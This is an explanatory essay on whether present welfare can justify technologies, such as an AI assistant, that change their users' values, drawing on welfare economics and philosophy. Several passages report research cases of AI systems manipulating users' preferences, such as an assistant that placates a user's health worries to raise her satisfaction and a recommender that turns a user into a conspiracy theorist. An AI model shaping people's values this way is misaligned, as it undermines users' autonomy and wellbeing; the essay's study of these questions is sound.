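# Can present human welfare justify technologies that change their users?

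## The question, and why ordinary cost-benefit reasoning does not settle it

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Governments and companies commonly defend a new technology by saying that it will improve welfare, making people healthier, richer, safer or happier, and that these gains will outweigh its drawbacks. But some technologies also change the people who use them. Someone who has lived for years with a car, a smartphone or an AI assistant may want different things from life than before. If how well a life goes depends partly on what the person wants, the technology has changed both the person's life and the standard for judging it. The question is whether the welfare of people as they are now can justify such a technology.

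The problem arises in ethics, where philosophers disagree about what makes a life good and which desires should count when a person's desires change. It also arises in welfare economics, which ranks policies and outcomes by how good they are for people. Economists call preferences endogenous when the policy, product or institution being evaluated has helped to produce them.

### A year with an assistant

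Ruth, an imaginary user, runs the office of a small charity. In January she starts consulting an AI assistant every day about decisions (whether to take a better-paid job, how to answer her brother) and writing (emails, funding reports, a eulogy). By December, her values, the quality of her judgment, and what she can do without help may all have changed.

The first change is in Ruth's values. In January she valued working things out alone and writing letters that sounded like her. In December she cares more about speed and ease, and her old attachment to first drafts seems vain to her. This change goes deeper than a nudge. If the assistant lists one loan first and Ruth picks it for that reason, the assistant has influenced her decision but not what she wants from a loan.

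Her judgement could get better or worse. The assistant has laid out the case against her first idea some three hundred times, so she may notice considerations she used to miss. Or she may have stopped checking for herself. Either change could leave what she ultimately wants the same, but it would affect how far anyone should trust her judgements, including her judgement of the assistant.

Ruth's unaided ability can be tested by taking the assistant away for a week and seeing how long the funding report takes her. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models how a loss of skill can outweigh the benefit of the assistance that caused it. In the model, a person is in either a high-skill or a low-skill state, and welfare is output minus the cost of effort. Better assistance raises welfare in both states but can also shift people towards low skill. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose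 Ruth spends half her time in each state, with a welfare of 10 when skilled and 4 when unskilled, for an average of 7. A better assistant raises the two figures to 11 and 5 but leaves her skilled only a fifth of the time, so her average falls to 6.2. The paper derives the result for a stylised case under a specific condition, so it shows only that such a loss is possible.

That calculation did not require Ruth's values to change. Ordinary accounting can record lost skill as a harm if someone looks for it. Worse judgement makes the evidence unreliable, because the main evidence is Ruth's own report. Changed values raise a different problem, because the evidence may be good but the standard for judging the outcome has changed. These three effects will often occur together. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective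 while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise that objective.

### What "present welfare" can mean

The phrase "present human welfare" has at least three meanings, and it is easy to shift between them when arguing about technology. It can mean the welfare of people alive now, rather than people who may exist later. It can mean welfare judged by the values people hold now. And it can mean welfare as researchers can now measure it, in years of life, income, survey answers or willingness to pay.

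In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the first meaning of "present human welfare" and relies on the third. He adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts the interests of existing people, and sets aside the "impersonal" one, which extends to everyone who might ever live. He then measures those interests in years of life. If people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

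Bostrom's more general formula weights life before and after the launch by its quality, and the second weight has to come from somebody's values. At a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the choice of values matters fairly little. If people today rated the later life at a tenth of the quality of their own, the acceptable risk would still be about 71%. The choice matters a great deal when the gain is modest. If life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, another case Bostrom considers, the acceptable risk is about a third at equal quality, but zero if people rate the later life, by their present values, at two thirds of the quality of life now. So an argument that considers only people alive today can still leave open whether their present or future values set the weights.

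Ruth is alive in both January and December. Even if the assistant serves her present welfare in the sense of serving an existing person, it may or may not serve her by the standards she held in January.

### Three families of theory

How much a change of values matters depends on what welfare is. In *As Innovations Drive Economic Growth, Do They also Raise Well-Being?*, Binder and Witt follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in sorting theories of welfare into three families.

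Hedonistic theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Both terms are meant broadly, so they cover grief and the enjoyment of a good argument. On this view, Ruth's year was good if it felt good. Her change of values matters only through its effect on her feelings, and a miserable evening in March counts the same as an equally miserable evening in December. The drawback of this view is that an assistant that flattered her all year would count as good for her if she enjoyed it.

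Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Standard economics uses a version of this view and usually infers people's wants from their choices. The view is attractive because nobody else has to decide what is good for Ruth. Many defenders count only the preferences a person would have if well informed, so wanting a drink without knowing it is poisoned does not count. This restriction excludes preferences based on mistakes, but it does not obviously exclude a preference that Ruth holds with full information in December and would never have formed without the assistant.

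According to objective list theories, some things benefit a person whether or not she wants them, usually including health, friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. If Ruth's ability to write her own eulogy for her father is one of these goods, she has lost something even if she no longer minds. Critics often object that it seems strange to call something good for a person who doesn't care about it, and that somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

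Endogenous preferences are therefore a bigger problem for some families of welfare theories than for others. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, point out that for anyone who judges welfare by happiness or another substantive good, a policy's influence on preferences is one more effect to forecast and doesn't change the standard. The problem is for preference theories, and cost-benefit analysis normally assumes a theory of this kind.

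### Where cost-benefit analysis needs a fixed standard

Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for the effects of a change and subtracts what the change costs. It uses money as a proxy for the strength of people's preferences. If those preferences stay the same, it makes no difference in principle whether the analyst asks people before or after the change, except for what they have learned in between.

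Suppose the assistant costs 40 a month. In January Ruth, who understands quite well what it does, would pay at most 20 for it. In December she would pay 60. The assistant produces a loss of 20 a month by her January preferences and a surplus of 20 by her December preferences. Both figures accurately reflect what she would pay at the time, so a better survey would not reconcile them.

Mattauch and Hepburn find the same structure in city planning. People who move from a city with good public transport to one built around the car tend to own fewer cars than their new neighbours, which suggests that the old city helped to form their tastes. How much people lose when car travel is restricted depends on how much they like to drive, which depends partly on the city the planner builds. Binder and Witt note a further difficulty with radically new products, which is that buyers may not yet have any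 preference about them. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2005) asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system with a measuring rod that changes with the system. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table.

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let A be Ruth's life with the assistant and B her life without it. Write u_E for the ranking by her earlier values (those she held before she used it), u_L for the ranking by her later values (those she holds after it has changed her), and u_W for the ranking by her values without the technology, meaning those she would have come to hold over the same year had she never used it. With fixed preferences the three rankings coincide. With endogenous preferences it is possible that

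u_E(B) > u_E(A), while u_L(A) > u_L(B).

Ruth is better off without the assistant by her earlier values, but better off with it by her later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health turns out to satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified by the outcome.

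The ranking u_W is needed because Ruth would have changed even without the assistant. She would have been a year older, with new colleagues, and might have lost someone close to her. Comparing her December ranking with her January one would attribute the effects of all this to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues use the same baseline when they define an AI system as influencing a person's preferences if those preferences evolve differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This baseline is good for isolating the technology's effect. It is less useful as a standard of welfare, because nobody observes the values Ruth would have had, and a year of ordinary change might have made her wiser or just more tired.

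Each inequality above compares two lives by a single set of values. Binder and Witt also make a comparison across the two sets, which they take from the philosopher Jon Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that people beforehand preferred their old way of life, that people afterwards preferred the new one, and that u_E(B) > u_L(A), meaning that the old life satisfied the old wants better than the new life satisfies the new, more ambitious ones. People would then refuse to go back, although they were more satisfied before. The last inequality makes sense only if satisfaction under different values can be measured on a common scale. A hedonist thinks it can, while von Weizsäcker treats utilities under different tastes as not comparable.

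He thinks cost-benefit analysis can still work. He proposes asking whether a person's situation improves over time. It improves at a given moment if, by the person's tastes at that moment, the present is at least as good as the recent past. He assumes that a path of improvements never leads back to its starting point. From this he derives that tastes are adaptive, a form of resistance to change in which people rate the state they live in more highly than they would from inside another state. He also proves that, under some further conditions, paths of improvement rank all the bundles of goods a person might consume, so measures such as consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay) keep their meaning.

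This result shows that changing tastes do not by themselves make welfare economics impossible, but it helps less with Ruth's case. Earlier steps have already shaped the tastes by which she judges each new one, so she can approve every small step and still end up somewhere she would have refused in January. When each of two states is preferred under the tastes adapted to it, von Weizsäcker himself thinks a direct comparison is not really feasible.

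Another way to defend the method is to say that only superficial preferences change. Perhaps Ruth always wanted to decide well and to be understood, and the assistant has changed only her view of how to do so. Mattauch and Hepburn take this idea seriously, but they doubt that analysts can identify such fundamental preferences, expect that these preferences would leave most practical choices open, and add that even they may shift over generations. The last worry matters little over a single year, but the first two still apply. For example, "being understood" is too vague for an analyst to tell whether Ruth achieves it with a letter she approved but did not write.

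### Four cases

Setting u_W aside for a moment, Ruth's earlier and later values can each approve or disapprove of life with the assistant.

| Earlier values | Later values | An example from Ruth's year |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | She wanted to answer letters on time, now does, and is glad of it. |
| Disapprove | Disapprove | She feared losing the ability to write alone, has lost it, and minds. |
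| Disapprove | Approve | She disliked the thought of discussing her family with a machine, and now would not be without it. |
| Approve | Disapprove | She wanted to become brisk and decisive, has become so, and finds the life thin. |

If Ruth would disapprove of the assistant under both her January and her December values, a case for it based on her preferences fails. If she would approve under both, the case looks sound, but she might have disapproved under the values she would have developed without the assistant. She might, for example, have come to love slow writing, and she would not know this in either January or December. Carroll and colleagues propose a demanding test that covers this possibility. An AI system's conduct is "unambiguously desirable" only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of values they could come to hold. They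 concede that the test may often permit only inaction.

The hard cases are the two in which the user approves of the change only beforehand or only afterwards. When approval comes only afterwards, the technology has helped to produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. But much good education and therapy looks the same from outside, and a rule that disregarded all later approval would reject those too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he wants never to see conspiracy material, and afterwards he wants to see it always. They observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome, so knowing how a person ranks the outcomes before and after may not be enough to decide whether the influence is justified.

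If a person approves of a change beforehand but not afterwards, she gets what she asked for but no longer wants it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but living as a poet would make him averse to it, so the assistant would have fulfilled an ambition he no longer had. This cannot happen if tastes are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense and have settled before the change, because anyone who approves beforehand will then also approve afterwards. Derek's tastes instead turn against the life he has, as do those of anyone who tires of what they have.

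Ethics and welfare economics offer five main answers to the split cases:

- The user's earlier values decide, because they are the ones from which she chooses and the technology has not yet touched them.
- Her later values decide, because by then she knows what the life is like; one version is the "as judged by themselves" test, which accepts an intervention if the people it affects would, on reflection, judge themselves better off for it.
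- Both sets of values count, and the task is to find defensible weights for them.
- Neither set has the last word, because happiness, health, knowledge or other goods benefit her whatever she values.
- The way the change came about matters before any of this, since a change that respected her ability to determine her own values has a standing that manipulation lacks.

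## Judging by the values users hold before the change

When Ruth decides in January whether to start using the assistant, she can only decide by the values she holds then. She may predict that she will care more about speed by December, but that prediction doesn't make her care more about it now. In standard decision theory, people likewise choose by their current preferences alone, as Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the philosophical debate.

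Consent also has to come from users before the change. A surgeon needs a patient's agreement before operating and cannot rely on the patient's later gratitude instead, especially if the operation itself would produce that gratitude.

Another advantage of a standard fixed in advance is that nobody can meet it by changing what users value. A company that promises to leave users better off in their own judgment can keep its word by improving their lives or by lowering what they expect from life, and the second may be cheaper. Something like the second happened to Alice, who ended up content with eating badly. If January's values set the standard, Ruth pays more for the assistant than it is worth, however fond of it she becomes. This standard still allows for changes in her beliefs. If the assistant saves her more time than she expected, a defender of earlier values counts the extra time, at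 the value she placed on time in January.

These arguments support slightly different conclusions. When Ruth decides in December whether to renew her subscription, her present values are her December ones, and she can consent again. So the arguments from choice and consent favour the values of whoever is deciding now. Only the argument from a fixed standard favours Ruth's January values even in December. A regulator that reviews the assistant a year after its launch faces the same difficulty, since the users it consults have already changed.

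January may also seem an arbitrary date, because Ruth's values that month were partly shaped by her schooling and her phone. A defender can answer that the right date depends on which technology is being assessed. Assessing the assistant requires her values just before it began to affect her, and assessing the phone would require an earlier date. Without an end date, though, the standard would become lock-in, where present values are fixed and nobody can revise them.

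### Agar and Cohen on keeping what people have

The philosopher Nicholas Agar reasons similarly about technologies far more powerful than Ruth's assistant. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that the value of an experience is relative to a species, and that people therefore have a strong reason to remain human. He argues against radical enhancement, which would expand human capacities far beyond what is now possible. The proposals he examines include making people cleverer than the greatest geniuses and adding thousands of years to their lives.

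The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) sets out the argument in numbered steps. It starts from the premise that people should honour or promote what is valuable, which the blog's author supplies and considers fairly innocuous. Another premise, species-relativism, is that what is valuable for humans may differ from what is valuable for other kinds of being. It follows that people should not pursue radical enhancement if they would lose much of what is valuable by human standards. An enhanced person might sincerely disagree, and might find human friendship and music unsatisfying. But she would be judging by the standards of what she had become, while the people who have to decide whether to pursue enhancement are still human.

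Critics reply that the argument is circular, since the fact that people are human does not show that they should stay human. They also doubt that anyone can say where humanity ends, for instance whether a person with many implants but unaltered genes is still human. A defender can avoid drawing a sharp boundary by asking whether particular things people value, such as raising children or friendship between equals, would survive the change. That makes the argument more plausible, but it also changes the argument by making it depend on what people value. Some people already long to leave human limits behind, so radical enhancement fits the values they hold beforehand. Agar's standard is based on the species, so a change can fail it even when it fits a particular person's earlier values.

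In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a different reason for resisting replacement. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. A person can value a thing for the amount of value in it, but also as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to her. Cohen also thinks that people should accept some things as given. In a passage quoted by the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he acknowledges that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value."

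*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then later gives him ten new children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. Ruth's letters are a much smaller matter, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the assistant's letters are a little better than hers, even by her January standards. If she only wanted good letters, she should switch, but on Cohen's view she has some reason to keep writing her own.

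How much this adds depends on where the reason comes from. *Philosophy, et cetera* argues that love and attachment distort people's preferences in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational, and objects to Cohen's turning these distortions into a principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Ordinary weighing would then often protect old things without a special principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts instead from people's attachment to things that make up part of their lives and the pain of breaking those attachments. This is easier to accept but may protect less, because an objection based on that pain does not seem to apply to an assistant that painlessly wears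 an attachment away over a year.

Cohen's principle also protects whatever valuable things exist at the time. If Ruth makes friends during the year through the assistant, she has a reason in December to keep them. So the principle is a reason for caution about adopting a technology and, later, about abolishing it.

### Choosing a life one cannot yet know

The case for earlier values depends on the earlier self being able to judge the life that the change would bring. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts this in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which started a large debate. In her terms, an experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this without it. It transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives tasting Vegemite as a probable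 example of epistemic transformation alone, and says falling in love can bring both. Paul's main example of both is becoming a parent.

Her argument begins with the usual account of rational choice. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a value v and a probability p, and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A person making a choice picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest total value. Paul thinks that part of an outcome's value lies in what it is like to live through it, and that people estimate this part by imagining themselves there. Someone who has never had that kind of experience cannot do this, so she lacks several of the values she needs to compare totals. If the experience would also change her preferences, she must choose whether her present or her future preferences should set those values.

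If Paul is right, Ruth's disapproval in January may count for little, like the opinion of someone choosing between paintings who has never seen colour. Several philosophers reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that becoming a parent might not be transformative for such a person, since the relevant transformation would have happened earlier. This answer preserves her definition but means that it covers fewer cases, and Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, suspects that very few experiences strictly meet it. Villiger also reports a meta-analysis in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. Gaining a new sense, such as hearing, is still a hard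 case for all these replies. A year with an assistant seems a much milder change, since Ruth has had helpful colleagues before.

Ruth can also ask people who have already used it. Paul accepts that their reports could make a choice rational. In her example of someone deciding whether to become a vampire, overwhelming evidence shows that people who become vampires are happy with the choice. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Paul thinks such a choice would still lack authenticity, because it would not reflect the chooser's own understanding of the life or of her preferences. A defender of earlier values can object more simply that the vampires are judging by vampire values. Users' factual reports are more useful, because Ruth can ask how long a funding report now takes them without help and judge the answer by what she cares about in January. Villiger warns that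 this may not be enough, since the unknown feel of a life could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known about it.

The view could be revised to count only what Ruth would want in January if she were fully informed. This works for ordinary facts about prices and side effects, but less well for experiences that would change her values. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel's observation that an experience can make a person appreciate the importance of facts they already knew. If being fully informed includes having had the experience, the fully informed Ruth has already changed, and judging by her values comes close to judging by the values she holds in December.

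Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. She argues that a person can't rationally choose to become a parent because of what it will be like, but can rationally choose it to find out what it is like and who she will become. This fits the earlier-values view fairly well, since the person has this curiosity before the change. Few philosophers have accepted Paul's solution, however. Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown feel of an outcome can outweigh every other value, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. Discovery is also little help to someone choosing between two lives that would both transform her. And as the International Encyclopedia of Ethics notes, a person who chooses discovery may come to wish she hadn't. A further difficulty for technology is that harmful products often offer discovery too; an addictive drug, for example, would teach Ruth a great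 deal about who she could become.

Paul's problem also affects what consent covers. Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that are themselves the transformation, such as a wealthy plastic surgeon's commitment to volunteer work in a war zone. The surgeon chooses her new self along with her new life, whereas Ruth only subscribes to a service and is changed by hundreds of small uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love as working this way, since no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but the result decades later is one the person could not have imagined. Someone whose values change gradually like this may have agreed to every step without agreeing to the overall change. The earlier-values view can at least explain why that matters, and a defender would want the company to warn Ruth about the likely change as well as the price.

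### Education and moral progress

If we judge changes only by the values people held beforehand, we seem to have to condemn many changes that people admire. Universities aim to transform their students, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes from their mission statements, and some students arrive with no wish to be transformed. A young man who enrols because he wants a good salary and leaves caring about poetry might have refused that change at eighteen. Religious conversion and moral reform can change a person's values even more. Saul persecuted Christians before his conversion on the road to Damascus, and by the values he held then, becoming the Apostle Paul was a disaster.

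The question here concerns the welfare of the person who changes. A reform can be right even if it makes some of the people it changes worse off by their earlier values. The case for abolishing slavery, for example, rested on the people who were enslaved, so it did not need slaveholders' approval, before or after. Children are a separate case because their values are still forming. Adults therefore make many choices for them, and few people think a toddler's preferences should decide whether she learns to read.

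For adults, a defender of the earlier-values view can add that many students want to become more knowledgeable or less prejudiced before they know what that will involve, so they already value the change in general terms. This argument applies to much of education, but not to the young man who wanted only the salary. His course may still have benefited him, because he came to love something worth loving or because he is happier. Neither explanation relies on his earlier values, so someone who finds them convincing has reason to doubt that earlier values determine welfare.

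### The reversal test

Attachment to earlier values may also rest on a mistake. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. Part of their evidence is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose the service they already had and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service. Von Weizsäcker's adaptive tastes might produce a similar pattern without any error, if each group had come to like what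 it was used to. Bostrom and Ord say that it is hard to prove irrationality from any single study.

To test for status quo bias, they would ask someone who thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move either way makes things worse. A trait like intelligence can take a wide range of values, and only a few of those can be local optima. It would be a surprising coincidence if today's level were one of them, so she needs to explain why it is. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

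Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might give:

- **Evolution may have set the trait at its best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is much less plausible for intelligence, because people no longer live as their ancestors did, and evolution selects for reproduction and not for wellbeing.
- **Changing may cost too much.** The United States might reasonably keep its old units although the metric system is better. But the costs of a transition come once, while the benefits of higher intelligence would last.
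- **The change may be too risky.** Uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as losses, and early hominids debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or literature.
- **Enhancement may not benefit the people who exist now.** A very large change might even replace a person with someone else. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

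The double reversal test deals with all four together. In its scenario, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and as the damage heals everyone will become cleverer than before the poisoning. Adding more poison to keep intelligence where it was seems absurd. If it is better to let intelligence rise then, it would seemingly also have been good to raise it in the first place, without the poison. Anyone who refuses to add the poison has already taken the risks and transition costs into account.

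Cohen's principle gives opponents of enhancement part of an answer. According to Nebel, both raising and lowering intelligence might damage valuable things that exist now, such as present ways of life, so opponents have some reason to resist either change. He stresses that other reasons may outweigh this one, and the poisoned water case suggests that they often do, since almost nobody would keep a population slightly brain-damaged to preserve its culture. Opponents could reply that deliberately poisoning people wrongs them whatever the result, so refusing to do it does not prove that higher intelligence is better. Bostrom and Ord allow that the two situations may differ in this respect. But their argument concerns only consequences, and judged by consequences alone, the double test seems hard to resist.

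Nebel has a more general reply for anyone who thinks welfare depends on preferences. Full information would not always remove people's preference for the status quo. A theorist could declare that such preferences do not count, but that assumes the conclusion. So a preference theorist has trouble explaining why Ruth's preference for her present life should count for less just because it is her present life.

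The test also relies on the judgement of present people, who find it absurd to poison the water because they already want cures, knowledge and better decisions. Someone who changes her mind about intelligence because of the test has learned what her earlier values imply. She corrects a mistake in how she applied those values but keeps the values themselves.

Ruth's ends, such as her attachment to writing unaided, are different from her intelligence. Suppose she would dislike this attachment becoming much stronger or much weaker. Her preference for its current level would be no coincidence, because the attachment is closely connected to the values she judges it by. The double test also applies here. Suppose a bereavement makes her so particular about her letters that she cannot send one without ten drafts, and she uses the assistant to get back to her January level. When the grief lifts, continued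 use would leave her caring less about her own voice than she did in January. By her January values, she should probably stop using it then, and if so, the test provides no case for using the assistant in ordinary times.

Bostrom and Ord could object that an ethical judgement should do more than record what someone happens to like. That is a fair objection to using Ruth's values to decide what is good for the world, but a weaker one to using them to decide what is good for Ruth, at least if preferences determine welfare. They also concede that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict when the change is very large, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum. Agar can therefore resist the test more easily than someone who opposes a modest improvement in memory. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*,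 argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof.

### Verdicts on the four cases

If we judge by the values Ruth held in January, two of the four cases are easy. The assistant was good for her because it got her letters answered on time, whatever she would have come to value without it, and bad for her because it took away her ability to write alone.

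On this view, her new habit of discussing her family with a machine was also bad for her, even though she later approved of it. Judging by her earlier values means that a product can't count as good for her just because it changed her into someone who approves of it. But the habit would still count as bad if the conversations had made her wiser. Giving some weight to both her earlier and later values, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, could avoid this result.

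The assistant made her brisk and decisive, which she valued in January, so her later change of heart does not count against it, though her unhappiness might. If she also cared about being happy in January, a joyless year was bad by her January values, and she misjudged the trade-off. If she is cheerful in December and only thinks decisiveness is overrated, she has lost nothing on the earlier-values view. She can still cancel the subscription, because by then the decision is up to her December self.

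## Judging by the values users hold after the change

The main reason to judge the change by Ruth's later values is that by December she has experienced both ways of living. She has written letters alone for most of her adult life and with the assistant for a year, while in January she had only written them alone. She also has to live with the result. If she keeps the assistant for thirty years, it seems odd to judge all those years by the values she held just before she started.

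Some changes that people endorse only afterwards look like plain improvements, as with the student who came to love poetry. Suppose a man never learned to read and sees no point in books, and his employer sends him to a literacy class. Two years later he reads novels and would hate to give them up. The employer may have been high-handed, but learning to read was surely good for the man.

If we judge by the values Ruth holds after the change, the verdicts on her two split cases reverse. By those values, her conversations about her family were good for her, and becoming brisk was bad for her.

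### Mill's competent judges

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, also trusted the judgment of people who had experienced both alternatives. He argued that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill applied this rule to whole ways of living as well as to single pleasures. He thought people who knew both kinds of life preferred the one that used their higher faculties, even if it brought more discontent. If a fool disagreed with Socrates about this, Mill thought it was because the fool knew only his own way of living.

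Many people start out loving noble things and later sink into idleness. Mill believed that they had first lost the ability to enjoy anything better, not that they had compared the two and chosen idleness. He likened the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies if nothing feeds it. So a competent judge of two pleasures must have experienced both and still be able to enjoy both.

Ruth may not meet this condition in December. After a year of approving drafts, she may remember her old way of writing but no longer enjoy finding the right sentence. If so, her preference for the assistant would count for little by Mill's standard. Her January preference would also count for little, because she had not yet tried the assistant. Better judges would be people who used an assistant for a year, gave it up for long enough to recover their skill and their pleasure in writing, and then chose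 whether to use it again.

Some changes allow no such judges. None of the contented vampires in Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) can go back and compare. Mill's condition is also easy to abuse, since anyone can dismiss an unwelcome preference by saying that the person has lost the capacity for something finer. With an assistant, at least, researchers could partly check for such a loss by asking people to write without help for a month.

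### The "as judged by themselves" test

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a similar idea into public policy with their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a different default, that steers people while leaving every option open. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this test is meant to discipline paternalism, not to escape the charge of it. Ideally, paternalism would then work like a satellite navigation system, which gives the driver a better route than she would find herself to a destination she has chosen.

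In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) says a nudge passes the test if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions. She would have all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed, unlimited reasoning power, and no irrational habits of thought such as status quo bias. She would also have to be glad that someone had nudged her, not just glad of the choice. Otherwise, a nudge could pass the test even if she would rather have made her own mistakes.

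These conditions leave some disputes open. Suppose an employer nudges a worker to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether the worker would agree depends on how much he discounts his own future. Some theorists would treat heavy discounting as an error and remove it before consulting him, while others would not.

Sunstein thinks most everyday nudges raise no such difficulty. In one example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. In another, Ted wants to stop smoking and manages it once cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. Both men would approve of the nudge before and after it, so the test gives the same answer at either time. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, as Ted does, 70% said they did.

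The test runs into a problem when the nudge creates the preference used to judge it. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it, but if the default were an expensive plan with wide cover, she would like that one. He also imagines Thomas, who is unsure about having an operation and follows his doctor's advice. Thomas is content whether the doctor recommends the operation or advises against it. Sunstein accepts that the test cannot choose between the two outcomes in either case.

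The economist Robert Sugden (2017) replies in *Better off, as judged by themselves* that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. If the standard is people's actual later preferences, he argues in a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off by his own judgement.

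Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions that transform a person's life. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so the test has no unique answer. The notation from the first section shows why. Ruth will hold the values behind u_L if she uses the assistant (life A) and those behind u_W if she doesn't (life B). It is possible that

u_L(A) > u_L(B), while u_W(B) > u_W(A).

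Each life is then better than the other by the values it produces. If we judge her choice by whatever values she ends up with, it will turn out to be right whether she takes the assistant or does without it.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that looking more directly at welfare might settle such cases, although they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared at all. Sunstein also mentions finding out what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. Both suggestions may be sensible, but they give the later self less authority. A direct measure of welfare could be used to override her judgment, and people making an active choice do so before they have lived with the result.

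The test can still rule out some changes. Sunstein imagines Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria. This nudge fails the test if she now eats salad and dislikes it, and passes if she likes it. Sunstein is not entirely comfortable with a test that people can pass by altering someone's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

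### Being glad afterwards

Elizabeth Harman's objection goes further because it applies even when the later self is well informed and perfectly reasonable. In one of her examples, as Pettigrew restates it, Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, both the virus and this risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap him for any other, including the healthier child she would have had later. She can truthfully say, "If I do it now, I'll be glad I did it," yet this seems a bad reason not to wait.

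Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that a person should have a preference now if she expects to have it reasonably in future, when she will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what is valuable. A similar principle looks plausible for beliefs. Someone who knows that better evidence will convince her tomorrow should be convinced today, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth stays the same. Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. Deborah's later preference will be reasonable because she will love her child, but it would not be reasonable now because she can't yet love a child who does not exist.

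Deborah will be glad whichever she chooses, so her gladness can't favour either option. Harman thinks this point misses part of the problem, because it would leave both choices looking acceptable when one is plainly worse. Choosing the option that would make a person gladder wouldn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be passionately glad, far more so than she would ever be about having been prudent.

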